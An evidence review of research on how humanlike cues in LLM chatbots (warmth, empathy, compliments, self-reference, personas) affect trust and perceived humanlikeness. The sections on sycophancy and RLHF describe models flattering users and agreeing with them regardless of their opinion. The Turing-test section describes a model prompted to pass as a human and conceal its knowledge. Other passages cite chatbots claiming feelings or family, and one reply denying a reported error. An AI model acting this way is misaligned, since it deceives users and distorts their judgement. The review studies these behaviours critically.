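Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, varied how Google's Gemini 2.0 talked in live chats. Their 115 participants, mostly students in Los Angeles, knew that they were using an AI. For 58 of them, the system prompt set the chatbot's warmth and its competence at a minimal, medium or maximal level. For the other 57, it used the same levels for cognitive empathy (understanding another person's perspective) and affective empathy (sharing the person's feelings). A model might show cognitive empathy by working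 out why a user is worried, and affective empathy by expressing worry too.

Each participant tried all nine combinations of levels and rated each version of the chatbot after two exchanges. This produced more than 2,000 exchanges but only about 1,035 sets of ratings. The table shows how much ratings on a seven-point scale rose above those for the minimal level.

| Quality varied | Humanlikeness, medium level | Humanlikeness, maximal level | Trust, medium level | Trust, maximal level |
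|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 1.02 | 1.31 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Competence | not significant | not significant | 1.97 | 2.31 |
| Affective empathy | 0.46 | 0.49 | not significant | not significant |
| Cognitive empathy | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

Competence had by far the largest effect on trust and no significant effect on humanlikeness. The reported test implies that average humanlikeness ratings differed by at most about 0.25 points between any two levels of competence. The competence instructions changed ratings of competence by 2.97 points, about as much as the warmth instructions changed ratings of warmth (2.83), so weak instructions don't explain the lack of a significant effect on humanlikeness.

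Kadambi and colleagues explain the result for trust by saying that people trust an AI that seems coherent and reliable. This is unsurprising, because the minimally competent chatbot, a history tutor, was close to useless at answering questions about history. People rated its answers about three points less useful than those of the most competent version.

The result for humanlikeness may arise because people use competence to judge whether a chatbot is good and warmth to judge whether it is like a person. People expect computers to know facts, and many humans don't know them, so a correct answer is weak evidence that its source resembles a human. Warmth is stronger evidence because people associate it much more with humans than with machines. This is only an interpretation, as the experiment did not ask participants how they made their judgements.

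Competence made people feel closer to the chatbot, by 0.4 to 0.5 points, and see it as more similar to themselves. People can apparently feel closer to a useful chatbot without finding it more human. A researcher who measured only closeness could easily mistake that closeness for anthropomorphism.

Instructions to show affective empathy raised humanlikeness but not trust, while instructions to show cognitive empathy raised both. But the cognitive empathy instructions raised ratings of cognitive empathy by only 0.31 points, less than the affective instructions did (0.46). They raised ratings of competence more, by 0.80 points. A reply that takes account of what the user wants is usually a better answer, so the gain in trust may be another effect of competence.

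### More warmth than the model already has

Most of the gains came between the minimal and medium levels. Raising warmth from medium to maximal added another 0.29 points of humanlikeness, which was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and only 0.06 points of trust. Participants noticed the extra warmth, since their warmth ratings rose by 1.08 points. A ceiling effect is also unlikely, because even the warmest version averaged only about 4.2 out of 7 for humanlikeness.

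Commercial LLMs are already friendly. If their usual manner is at or above the medium level, extra emotional phrasing should make them seem only slightly more human. Kadambi and colleagues didn't test Gemini without special instructions, so their experiment doesn't show where its ordinary manner falls on their scale.

The design probably exaggerated the effects as well. Each person met warm and cold versions of the same chatbot in quick succession and rated its warmth every time, which made the differences hard to miss. Maximal warmth raised humanlikeness ratings by about a fifth of the scale's range, compared with about a twentieth for sociable talk in the six-country GPT-4o study, where each person met only one version. The minimal level may also have been colder than any chatbot a company would release.

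Kadambi and colleagues write that high warmth without competence made the chatbot seem less human and more frustrating, and they connect this with concern about chatbots that agree too readily. Their statistics don't support the claim, because the interaction between warmth and competence was not significant for humanlikeness (p = 0.154) or frustration. The results are compatible with warmth helping competent and incompetent versions equally.

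### How the topic changed the ratings

Kadambi and colleagues gave each participant one topic to discuss with the chatbot. People who discussed a personal topic (relationships or a healthy lifestyle) rated the chatbot as more humanlike than people who discussed biology or American history. The averages were 4.09 and 3.32 in the warmth and competence group, and 3.92 and 3.24 in the empathy group. In the warmth and competence group, people with a personal topic also felt closer to the chatbot (2.51 against 1.68). Trust did not differ significantly by topic.

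In the paper's analysis, ratings were higher across the board for personal topics. Allowing the effects of warmth and competence to vary by topic explained little of the remaining variation in the ratings. The abstract nevertheless says that personal topics "amplified" the effects of warmth and empathy, which would mean that warmth adds more to a conversation about a breakup than to one about photosynthesis.

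The ratings may be higher partly because the topic changes what an LLM writes. People also rated the chatbot as warmer when they discussed a personal topic with it (4.37 against 3.80), although the instructions about warmth were the same. A question about a quarrel with a friend invites a more sympathetic reply than one about cell division. Users may also reveal more about themselves when they ask for relationship advice, and so feel closer to the chatbot. With only about 30 people in each group, the 0.77-point difference in humanlikeness has a wide 95% interval, from about 0.1 to 1.4.

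### Compliments, agreement and small talk

Several kinds of sociable talk may work less well together than separately. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, studied this with sycophancy, the tendency of LLMs to flatter users and agree with them too much. Their 224 participants discussed self-driving cars with GPT-4o for about six minutes. Some versions of the chatbot sided with users once they had stated an opinion, while others kept presenting both sides. Some complimented users with phrases such as "That's an excellent point!", while others stayed neutral and professional.

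Compliments increased social presence by 0.54 points on a seven-point scale, or about 0.3 standard deviations. Agreement made people less irritated and less inclined to look for flaws. The combination scored lower on authenticity, which Sun and Wang measured by asking whether the replies felt artificial, insincere or designed to please. Higher scores in the table mean the chatbot seemed more authentic.

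| | Presented both sides | Agreed with the user |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral tone | 3.71 | 4.09 |
| Compliments | 4.03 | 3.55 |

Compliments alone and agreement alone each seemed to raise the chatbot's authenticity score, but the chatbot with both scored lowest. The interaction contrast of (3.55 − 4.03) − (4.09 − 3.71) = −0.86 points is significant (p = 0.033), but its 95% interval is about −1.65 to −0.07, so the true contrast could be very small.

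The differences between individual pairs of chatbots are less certain. Sun and Wang report that, among the complimentary chatbots, the one that presented both sides seemed significantly more authentic than the one that agreed. But the gap was 0.48 points, and with the standard errors they give, it would have to be about 0.56 to be significant. The chatbot that both complimented and agreed scored only 0.16 points below the one that did neither. The experiment therefore supports the claim that compliments and agreement weaken each other's effects better than the claim that together they do harm.

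The participants' comments make the reason fairly clear. Of those who received both compliments and agreement, 26 were sceptical, and one compared the chatbot to a "yes man". A participant who used the neutral, agreeable version thought it agreed because he was "making good points". Agreement is easier to take as sincere without praise, so users may be less likely to notice that the model would have agreed with the opposite opinion too.

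The evidence on trust is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Sun and Wang reported only an indirect effect of the combination on trust, in which the combination lowers authenticity and lower authenticity then lowers trust. Both ratings came from the same questionnaire, so the link between them is weak evidence that lower authenticity causes lower trust. Two of the three confidence intervals for the indirect effects are also much narrower than their standard errors imply.

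Participants also barely noticed the difference in tone. They rated the complimentary chatbot 4.97 for being friendly, warm and complimentary, and the neutral one 4.81. In a pilot study, the gap had been 0.70 points. GPT-4o may have stayed polite and encouraging even when prompted to avoid praise, in which case the experiment compared two friendly chatbots that differed only slightly in warmth.

In *The Role Of Self-Referential Social Cues and Small Talk*, Meywirth (2026) varied whether an LLM that coached people on health habits referred to itself and whether it made small talk. Self-reference increased anthropomorphism, which was associated with greater trust, but self-reference and small talk together could have adverse effects. Meywirth suggests an "uncanny valley", the discomfort that people may feel at something almost but not quite human.

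Suspicion is another possible explanation. Users know that an AI coach has no weekend plans, so a coach that both chats and talks about itself may seem to be pretending. This would fit the eight interviews about LLM coaching in Meywirth, Janson and Söllner's *Personalized Coaching for Lifestyle Behavior Change through Large Language Models*, where users wanted authenticity but had reservations about making an AI seem human. It would also fit Sun and Wang's finding that the chatbot seemed least sincere when it had two ways of pleasing the user.

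Meywirth's finding that self-reference increased anthropomorphism can be reconciled with the null result for "I". When a coach refers to itself, users have more to interpret than a pronoun in "Here's what I found", and more reason to read what the coach says.

### Conversational skills in health chatbots

*Effectiveness of Communication Competence in AI Conversational Agents for Health* (Qin, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 experiments that gave health chatbots better conversational skills, and pooled 25 of them, with 4,525 participants. The review excluded chatbots with avatars or bodies, so its results concern conversation, not appearance. It identified 11 strategies, including self-disclosure, humour, small talk, greetings and, most commonly, empathy, which 18 studies used.

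| Outcome | Pooled effect, in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions of the chatbot, such as trust and liking | 0.45 | 0.24 to 0.66 |
| Psychological outcomes, such as mood and stress | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 |
| Use, such as willingness to use it and disclosure | 0.11 | −0.05 to 0.26 |
| Health outcomes, such as intending to follow advice | 0.18 | −0.13 to 0.50 |

Qin and colleagues don't report how many of the experiments used an LLM. The number must be small, because their search ended in December 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's release, and some of the experiments date back to 2008. In four of the 31 experiments, a person secretly operated the chatbot. The researchers leave the question of whether LLMs change the effects to future work.

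Sociable talk by LLMs has mostly had smaller effects than the pooled 0.45. It raised GPT-4o's humanlikeness by about 0.15 standard deviations in the six-country study, and compliments raised social presence by about 0.3 in Sun and Wang's study. Smaller effects would be expected if LLMs already have most of the skills that researchers used to add. But the studies measured different outcomes, and the older experiments may have overestimated the effects. Qin and colleagues rated only one of the 25 older experiments as having a low risk of bias and 11 as having a high risk.

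They also found that the effects on use and on psychological outcomes were smaller in more recent publications. The effect on psychological outcomes fell by 0.26 standard deviations per year, which would soon reduce the average effect to zero if the trend continued. Qin and colleagues suggest that the novelty of sociable chatbots wore off or that users came to expect more. Either explanation could apply to LLMs, but the studies of psychological outcomes all appeared after 2019, so the trend covers only a few years and may also come from differences between a handful of studies.

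The most useful result for a designer is probably that people thought better of a chatbot with social skills, though there is no clear evidence that they used it more or told it more. The health outcomes are even less certain because they come from only three studies, and the average ranges from 0 to 0.44 depending on which study is left out.

### Fixed phrases and fitted replies

The word "empathy" covers two different kinds of reply in these experiments. Suppose a user writes that her biopsy results are three weeks late. A rule-based chatbot can answer "I'm sorry to hear that", a fixed phrase that suits almost any complaint. An LLM can write that three weeks is a long time to wait for such news and suggest whom she could call. The second reply may express no more sympathy than the first, but it shows that the system has taken into account the delay and why it matters.

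In an experiment by Liu and Sundar, one chatbot began every response by saying sorry, while another acknowledged the user's feelings and situation. Qin and colleagues' review counts both as empathy. It lists "contingency", which means building a reply on what the user said earlier, as a separate strategy. Five studies used it, for instance by having the chatbot summarize the conversation or mention the user's eating habits. A reply can be contingent or emotional without being both.

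The distinction is less sharp for an LLM, which can choose when to use a fixed phrase, so even its clichés are partly fitted to the conversation. Sun and Wang's prompt supplied stock compliments but told GPT-4o to use them naturally. A scripted chatbot might congratulate a user on a divorce because it detected the word "finally", but an LLM would seldom make that mistake.

How well a reply fits the user's message could affect trust by changing how competent the chatbot seems. A reply that picks up the important detail is evidence that the system understood the question. In Kadambi and colleagues' experiment, instructions for cognitive empathy, which asked for attention to the user's point of view, raised ratings of competence and trust, while instructions for affective empathy did not significantly raise either. This is consistent with sympathy making a chatbot seem human and understanding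 making it seem reliable. But Gemini tailored all the replies to the user it was talking to, so no group received equally emotional replies that were not tailored.

Some evidence suggests that replies can create closeness without being tailored to the person. In the experiment by Kleinert and colleagues, closeness grew even though the prewritten answers matched only the questions, not what each participant had written.

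An experiment by Meng and colleagues (2023), included in the review by Qin and colleagues, comes closest to a direct test. Participants talked to a support chatbot that people secretly operated. In the more contingent version, the chatbot repeated what participants had disclosed and referred to their particular situation. These participants did not feel significantly more emotionally validated than those who received less contingent replies, although Qin and colleagues also cite the experiment as evidence that conversational skill can help people rethink a stressful situation. The null result is a reason not to assume that most of the benefit of empathy comes from how well replies fit the person, but the experiment tested human operators rather than a language model.

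None of these experiments compares a fixed emotional phrase with an emotional reply fitted to the user's problem in an LLM chatbot. An experimenter could have the model write one sympathetic sentence for each user, then show half the users a sentence written for someone with a different problem. If the advice were equally good and the sentences similar in length and warmth, the difference between the groups would be the effect of fit. A third group that received only the advice would show whether mismatched sympathy was better than none.

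## Which humanlike cues does the model produce by itself, and can they be removed?

In most of these experiments, the researchers told the model how warm to be or wrote its emotional phrases. An LLM also apologizes, encourages people and calls itself "I" without being told to.

### Where the language comes from

An LLM learns phrases such as "I think" and "I see" from its training text, along with when people use them. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (Karami, Lutz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes cues that developers seem to have designed, such as polite offers of help, from cues that may have emerged by accident. Its examples of the second type include ChatGPT's comparison of understanding a hard question to a light turning on in a dark room. However, the prompt had asked what understanding "feels like", so the user had invited such a reply.

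In *HumT DumT*, Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025) found that LLM replies have a more humanlike tone than ordinary web text, and they infer that the tone comes from later training on example conversations and people's preferences. The comparison is loose because much web text isn't addressed to anyone in particular, while every LLM reply answers somebody. Asking one model the same questions before and after its later training would be more informative.

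Preference training can strengthen some social habits even if nobody wants it to. Developers ask people to choose between replies, train a second model to predict those choices as a "reward", and adjust the LLM so that high-reward replies become more common. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that the effect on agreement depends on how agreement and reward go together in the model's replies before the adjustment. If a share *p* of those replies agrees with the user, a small adjustment changes that share in proportion to

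*p*(1 − *p*) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for disagreeing)

If the people who compared replies liked being agreed with, the bracket can be positive, and the model becomes more agreeable.

Preference training should make an LLM's tone slightly less humanlike, because Cheng and colleagues found that people tend to prefer the less humanlike of two replies. When they trained a version of Meta's Llama 3 on 500 randomly chosen preferences, its tone did become less humanlike. The friendly tone may therefore come more from the example conversations than from the preferences. Developers can also deliberately train a model to chat like a person. In *Toward Anthropomorphic Dialogue* (2026), a model with such training passed every item on a humanlikeness checklist 39% of the time, compared with 32% for the best model without it.

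The system prompt can change this manner without any retraining, as it did for Kadambi and colleagues' warm and cold versions of Gemini.

The user's wording also affects the cues, as two ChatGPT replies collected by Karami and colleagues show. When one user reported that a script was still producing a syntax error on line 12, ChatGPT apologized for the confusion, said the latest version had no syntax errors, and asked for the exact error message. When another user was upset that nobody believed in their efforts to lose weight, ChatGPT said it was sorry to hear that, explained that change takes time, and encouraged the user to celebrate their achievements and believe in themselves.

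Both replies use the first person and contain some kind of apology, but the first apology is polite and the second is sympathetic. The polite apology did little for the first user, since the same reply denied the error the user had just reported. Karami and colleagues describe a similar pattern across their material. Technical questions mostly drew language about the chatbot's limits, emotional ones drew empathetic language, and requests to play a role drew the most humanlike language.

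Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, tested the user's influence on the chatbot by having LLMs play both the user and the chatbot in thousands of conversations. When they described the simulated user as neurotic, the share of chatbot messages that interpreted the user's thoughts or feelings was 7.7 percentage points higher than with the ordinary simulated user. The scenarios and the chatbot's instructions were the same in both cases, so the difference came from what the simulated user wrote.

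### Counting humanlike behaviour in conversations

*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) introduces AnthroBench, a benchmark that tracks 14 humanlike behaviours over several turns. Some are claims the chatbot makes about itself, such as having a childhood, a body or emotions. Others, such as empathy and validation (affirming the user's feelings or views), build a relationship with the user.

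The researchers wrote 120 opening questions, including one about the chatbot's favourite childhood activity, and adapted each to eight scenarios. For each of the 960 resulting openings, an LLM playing the user held a five-turn conversation with each of four models, all since replaced by newer ones. Three LLMs checked every reply for 13 of the 14 behaviours, and a behaviour counted as present if at least two of them found it. The researchers measured the fourteenth, the use of first-person pronouns, with a simple word count.

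The four models behaved much alike. Validation and first-person pronouns were the only behaviours that appeared in more than half of every model's messages. Humanlike behaviour was most common in conversations about friendship and life coaching. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that developers train their models in similar ways, discouraging references to a family or childhood while encouraging friendliness.

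They also stress that, for nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the first turn. This is a good reason to test whole conversations, but it doesn't show that chatbots become more humanlike as they talk. If a rare behaviour were equally likely in each of the five turns, about 80% of its first appearances would come after the first turn. Humanlike messages also tended to follow other humanlike messages, but the topic could explain this, since a conversation about loneliness invites empathy at every turn.

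To check the benchmark against real users, Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,101 people talk for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro. A system prompt made the behaviours frequent in one version and rare in the other. People rated the first version 4 out of 5 for humanlikeness and the second 3.25. The reported test implies that if one user were picked at random from each group, the user of the first version would have given the higher rating about 71% of the time, counting ties as half.

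This is strong evidence that the 14 behaviours matter as a set, but it doesn't show which ones matter, because they all changed together. Some may matter much more than others, so a benchmark score that adds up pronouns and claims of a childhood could mislead.

### Scoring tone, sorting phrases and auditing replies

HumT, the measure from Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, gives any piece of text a single score for humanlike tone. It uses GPT-2, an early LLM, to estimate how probable the text is after "He said" or "She said", compared with "It said":

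HumT = log [ P(he or she said the text) / P(it said the text) ]

"Hello!" scores above zero because, in GPT-2's training text, the speaker of "hello" is far more often a person than a thing. Computer code scores below zero. The score uses only the first 300 characters of a text.

Four students who knew the project labelled texts as humanlike or not, including 60 LLM replies and 60 web texts chosen to test the HumT score. They agreed with each other fairly well, and the texts they called humanlike had higher HumT scores on average. So HumT seems to capture what people mean by a humanlike tone, at least people who already know the idea behind it. But the score doesn't take the user's message into account, so it can't distinguish sympathy that fits the user's problem from generic sympathy.

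Cheng and colleagues applied HumT to five collections, totaling more than 400,000 examples, in which people had chosen between replies. The preferred replies were consistently but only slightly less humanlike. In the collection with the largest gap, the ratio of "he or she said" to "it said" was about 4% lower for preferred replies. For greetings, the ratio was instead about 3% higher, though not significantly.

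These choices don't necessarily show a dislike of humanlike tone. In one of the paper's examples, the rejected reply to a programming question is "No problem, I can help you with that!", while the preferred one starts to explain the solution. Anyone who wanted an answer would choose the explanation, whether or not they liked a friendly tone. A better comparison would use two replies that give the same information in different tones.

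Karami and colleagues classified phrases by hand. They collected 2,000 ChatGPT replies from WildChat, a public set of conversations, half of them at random and half because they contained words such as "I", "you" or "we". They also wrote 100 prompts meant to draw out humanlike replies and put them to several OpenAI models. Two researchers coded the replies and settled disagreements by discussion. The result is 17 behaviours in five categories:

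- simulating inner experience, for example "I think"
- social framing, such as apologies and follow-up questions
- autonomy, such as refusing a request or explaining a choice
- identity, which includes any reference to itself
- emotion, such as enthusiasm and sympathy

The taxonomy is useful as a checklist, but it gives no frequencies, and the researchers didn't ask users whether the phrases seemed humanlike. They describe their coding as generous. They count "I see" as a hint of a body, because seeing is a sense, although most readers probably take it to mean "I understand". They also count "As an AI language model" as humanlike, because the chatbot refers to itself, so by their standard even denying being a person makes a chatbot more humanlike. They make a more useful observation when they note that disclaimers and humanlike language often occur in the same conversation, which suggests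 that a disclaimer doesn't change the rest of the chatbot's manner.

Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026), in *Not What, But How*, audited replies to real questions on a much larger scale. They took about 376,000 questions from Reddit forums about seven countries, on subjects from food to careers, and had three small open models answer each one. An LLM judge checked every reply for nine cues adapted from AnthroBench. The researchers left out claims of having a body because they thought a judge couldn't verify these reliably from text.

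Pawar and colleagues asked models ordinary questions once and told them to answer directly. No cue appeared in more than about 15% of any model's replies, and nearly all the cues that did appear were empathy, validation or emotion. In AnthroBench, every model validated users in more than half of its messages, but the conversation openings were designed to draw out humanlike behaviour. Pawar and colleagues' figure is probably closer to what someone asking for information would see, and AnthroBench's to what someone looking for company would see. The two studies also used different models and judges, so the size of the gap between their results means little.

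Two people checked 150 of the judge's labels for each cue and agreed with 83% to 100% of them. This is weak evidence that the judge was accurate on rare cues, because a judge that always answered "absent" would also be right nearly every time. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, was also one of the three models under test, and it rated Llama the least humanlike overall. When the researchers tried Gemma as the judge on a test set, the two judges agreed at a rate of only 0.73. The claim that cues were uncommon seems safer than the ranking of the models.

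### Why AnthroScore measures something else

*AnthroScore* (Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues, 2024) resembles these measures in name and formula, but it scores descriptions of technology. It hides the name of the technology in a sentence and has a language model guess the missing word. In "The chatbot apologized to her", it would hide "the chatbot" and compare the probability of human pronouns such as "he" and "she" with that of "it". The more probable the human pronouns, the more the sentence describes the chatbot as a person.

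AnthroScore usually can't score a chatbot's own messages. "I'm so sorry, that sounds exhausting" doesn't name a technology, so there is no word to hide. A research paper can score highly for writing that an algorithm "decides" something, even if the algorithm produces only numbers. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) used a version of the measure and found humanlike descriptions in 34% of research abstracts from January 2023 and 40% of those from December 2024. These figures describe how researchers write, and could have risen even if chatbots talked the same way throughout.

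Such descriptions may not affect readers much. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) compared humanlike and neutral descriptions of LLMs and found weak evidence of an effect on only one outcome. The other LLM results were inconclusive, so they don't rule out an effect.

AnthroScore can also help measure anthropomorphism in users' own descriptions of a chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues used it to score short paragraphs in which participants described the chatbot. For the more humanlike version, a human pronoun was about four times as likely to fit the typical description as a non-human one, compared with three times for the less humanlike version. This difference is less certain than the one in the ratings. The result would not be significant if the reported test included all 1,101 descriptions, so the researchers may have left some out.

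Measures of a chatbot's output can't replace measures of the user's response. In Yan and colleagues' simulations, telling the chatbot to be sycophantic made it present itself as having a mind more often, but hardly changed how often the simulated user treated it as having one. LLMs may be poor substitutes for people here, so this result is a hypothesis to test on real users.

### Passing for a human

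Some LLMs can talk so much like a person that people mistake them for one. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran 1,023 games in which an interrogator, either an undergraduate or an online worker, messaged a person and an AI system at the same time. After up to five minutes, the interrogator had to decide which was the human. The table shows how often interrogators chose the AI system, where 50% means they couldn't tell the difference.

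| AI system | With a persona | Without a persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 21% |
| ELIZA | not applicable | 23% |

The system prompt instructed GPT-4.5 to play a shy 19-year-old who liked video games and internet culture. It was to use slang, keep most replies under five words, leave out the full stop at the end of a sentence and show no "expansive world knowledge". Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with this prompt as the human significantly more often than they chose the real person.

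Even the models without a persona had a prompt that told them to convince the interrogator that they were human, and that supplied a name, a city and recent news. All the AI systems also delayed their messages to imitate reading and typing. The comparison shows that a particular character and style made a large difference among models already instructed to pass as human. It doesn't show how often people would mistake an LLM for a human if it had no such instructions and wrote in its ordinary manner.

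The study included ELIZA as a manipulation check, to test whether interrogators were just guessing. Random guessing would have given every system a score of about 50%, and the persona results would have meant little. Interrogators usually identified ELIZA as a machine, so they were paying attention. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, even though it converses far better.

Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed too sarcastic or rude to be an AI. Overall, interrogators mentioned style and the flow of the conversation more often than knowledge or reasoning, and their verdicts were more accurate when they took a lack of knowledge as a sign of humanity. These explanations suggest that by 2025 people saw a well-informed, helpful reply as a sign of a machine. Much of the persona prompt therefore made the model hide abilities that designers of older chatbots would have wanted.

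Mistaking a chatbot for a human is different from anthropomorphizing it while knowing that it is an AI. An interrogator who thinks GPT-4.5 is a student will naturally assume that it has feelings, because students do. Her mistake is about who is writing, so telling her the truth should correct it. A user who thinks a chatbot cares about her, even though she already knows it is an AI, has made a judgement about what AI systems are like.

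People can also find a chatbot humanlike without mistaking it for a human. Interrogators chose GPT-4o as the human in about a fifth of games, but 68% of the people in the first study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, who knew that it was an AI, called it somewhat or completely humanlike. The participants and questions differed, but the gap is still large. A chatbot's great politeness and helpfulness can make it easy to identify as an AI and also make it seem humanlike.

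### Taking the cues out

*Dehumanizing Machines* (Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed list of ways to make an LLM's replies less humanlike. In the study, 350 people in the United States each read four real exchanges with LLMs, highlighted the words that seemed humanlike, and rewrote each reply to make it less so. Two people saw each reply, and at least one of them found something humanlike in about 80% of the replies. That share may be high because the instructions told people to look for humanlike words.

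The rewrites and earlier papers together produced 28 kinds of edit. Some are obvious, such as removing "I", expressions of sympathy and claims of physical experience. Participants also removed follow-up questions, advice, customer-service phrases and information the user hadn't asked for, because a long explanation gave "the impression of a thought process". Some participants corrected typos and factual errors, since they saw mistakes as human. This is consistent with results from the Turing test, where a lack of knowledge helped a witness seem human.

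Several edits contradict each other. Participants removed "maybe" from some replies because it suggested doubt, and added it to others so that the system would not seem to hold an opinion. They deleted polite phrases that sounded like customer service, but added politeness to rude replies. Other edits left humanlike cues in place. One participant changed a chatbot's claim that it was a young teenager from 2008 to 2012 to say that it was a young AI in those years, which still implies that it was once young.

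Nobody in the study rated the rewritten replies, so the list shows only what people think would make a chatbot less humanlike. Earlier work adds only a little evidence, because just five of the 11 papers that had proposed such changes tested whether they reduced anthropomorphism.

Other experiments have tested a few of the edits on users, with mixed results. Cohn and colleagues found no significant effect of "I", while Kellij and Kerstholt found that terse notes made a chatbot seem slightly less human. In the US study reported in *CompanionSim* (2026), people liked simulated chatbots less and trusted their competence less when the chatbots added a disclaimer that they were AI, but the paper reports no matching drop in humanlikeness.

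Retraining can remove humanlike tone more thoroughly than editing phrases one by one. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky's method, DumT, trains a model on pairs of replies in which people preferred the less humanlike one. With only 500 pairs, it lowered Llama 3's scores on HumT, a measure of humanlike tone, without harming its overall performance on a standard benchmark. The researchers then showed people replies to 500 prompts for which the retrained model was noticeably less humanlike. A majority preferred the retrained model's reply for 40% of prompts and the original's for 36%. The difference was not significant, and its 95% interval runs from about −4 to 12 percentage points, so retraining probably didn't make the replies much less popular. Participants didn't rate how humanlike the replies were, so it remains to be tested whether users anthropomorphize the retrained model less.

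### What is left when the phrases are gone

If a designer removes the name, the pronouns and every mention of feelings from a chatbot, it might still tell the user whose biopsy results were late, "Three weeks is longer than most clinics take. The clinic can check whether the laboratory has sent the report." This reply contains none of the usual cues, but it answers her particular message, identifies the delay as the problem and suggests a sensible next step, which until recently only a person could have done.

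Some participants in the *Dehumanizing Machines* study thought that merely responding to the user was humanlike, but they left the responses in because a chatbot that doesn't respond is useless. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, use the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the underlying tendency to perceive a mind behind coherent, responsive language, even when the language is not good evidence of one. Ordinary pareidolia is seeing a face in an object such as a cloud or a power socket.

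If they are right, removing cues can only reduce anthropomorphism to the level that fluent conversation produces by itself. Ibrahim and colleagues' results fit this, since even the version of Gemini with few humanlike behaviours averaged 3.25 out of 5. But that version still showed some of these behaviours, and no group used a chatbot that lacked fluency, so fluency may not explain the whole rating.

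### Whether to remove them

The case for removing a humanlike cue is strongest when the cue is a false statement. A chatbot that says it has four sisters, or that it knows how social anxiety feels, misinforms users about what they are talking to. Removing the claim loses nothing useful unless the user has asked for fiction. Some people also dislike such language. One annotator in the DumT study objected to an AI implying that it was sorry, because an AI doesn't feel things. In the *CompanionSim* study, people liked chatbots slightly less when the system prompt told them to act as companions.

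A broader argument is about the harm anthropomorphism may cause. Freire and colleagues group 21 concerns under five headings, ranging from misplaced trust and emotional dependence to effects on institutions. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky found that humanlike tone in LLM replies correlates with language typical of women and of people with low status, so a deferential assistant may reinforce a stereotype. They measured all these qualities with the same model and similar phrases, which may exaggerate the correlations. The broader argument also holds only if the cue increases anthropomorphism, anthropomorphism causes the harm, and removing the cue undoes it. The evidence for the first condition is mixed, and the earlier experiments found that humanlike cues often left trust unchanged.

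Xiao, Ng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Humanizing Machines* that researchers have paid too much attention to risks. They want designers to adjust humanlikeness to the user's goals and the system's real abilities. Familiar conversational habits reduce the effort of using a system, and the paper cites possible benefits for education, health care and legal advice. It is a position paper, so it makes a case that cues could be useful but offers less evidence of how useful they are. But many participants in the *Dehumanizing Machines* study also found humanlike replies easier and more natural to use, including some whom the researchers had asked to remove the cues.

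The dispute is hardest to settle for empathy. Karami and colleagues describe an "empathy paradox", in which the replies that comfort people most are also the most likely to create misplaced trust and expectations of a relationship. A designer can't keep all the comfort and remove all the risk if both come from the same sentence, but may be able to separate them partly by keeping the attention to the user's situation and dropping the claim to share the feeling. For example, a chatbot that says "Three weeks is a long time to wait for that news" acknowledges the user's worry without implying that it has ever worried. Kadambi and colleagues' results offer some support for this, since only the instructions for cognitive empathy raised trust. But both kinds of empathy made the chatbot seem more human, so this change probably won't make it seem much less human.

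## Do the effects depend on the setting, the user and the length of use?

Most of the experiments described so far lasted a few minutes, and many used a video or a prepared exchange instead of a live conversation. Anyone who applies their results to a product assumes that a cue has the same effect in a real chat, on other kinds of users and after weeks of use.

### Reading about a chatbot and chatting with one

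In *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) studied reading and chatting in two German experiments. They preregistered both, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data.

In the first experiment, 862 people read a news article about an AI chatbot that had answered patients' questions better than doctors did. The article described the chatbot as warm and empathetic, as precise and objective, or in neither way. In the second, 868 people chatted briefly about brain–computer interfaces with either Kai, a chatbot with a human avatar and a warm manner, or InfoBot, which had a chip icon and wrote concisely. In both experiments, participants read an article that stressed either the benefits or the risks of AI.

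Silva Luna and colleagues conclude that the format determines which cues work, with machine-like wording increasing readers' trust and humanlike design building a relationship in a chat. However, they compare each type of wording with an article that had no cue, whereas for the chat they compare Kai with InfoBot. The table compares the humanlike version with the machine-like one in both formats. It shows how much higher the humanlike version scored on seven-point scales, calculated from the reported coefficients and averaged over the two kinds of article.

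| Rating | Reading | Chatting |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | −0.16 | −0.17 |
| Credibility | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| Usefulness | −0.13 | −0.11 |
| Intention to use | about 0 | −0.13 |
| Parasocial interaction | not measured | +0.48 |

The humanlike version scored slightly lower on trust in both formats, by almost the same amount. Silva Luna and colleagues call the difference in the chat negligible, but they tested it only among people who had read about AI's risks. Averaged over everyone, the difference just reaches significance (95% interval about −0.32 to −0.02), though trust is one of five outcomes and the result may be due to chance.

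Kai had a clear advantage of about 0.44 standard deviations in parasocial interaction, a one-sided sense of relationship like the one viewers may have with a television presenter. Readers did not answer the questions about parasocial interaction, so the experiments can't show whether the effect requires a conversation.

These results are mildly reassuring about the trust findings of the many studies based on screenshots and videos, but they provide no information about closeness. The reassurance is only mild because the two experiments also differed in their topics and cues, which could have cancelled out an effect of format, and because the German article only described a chatbot, whereas a screenshot shows an exchange.

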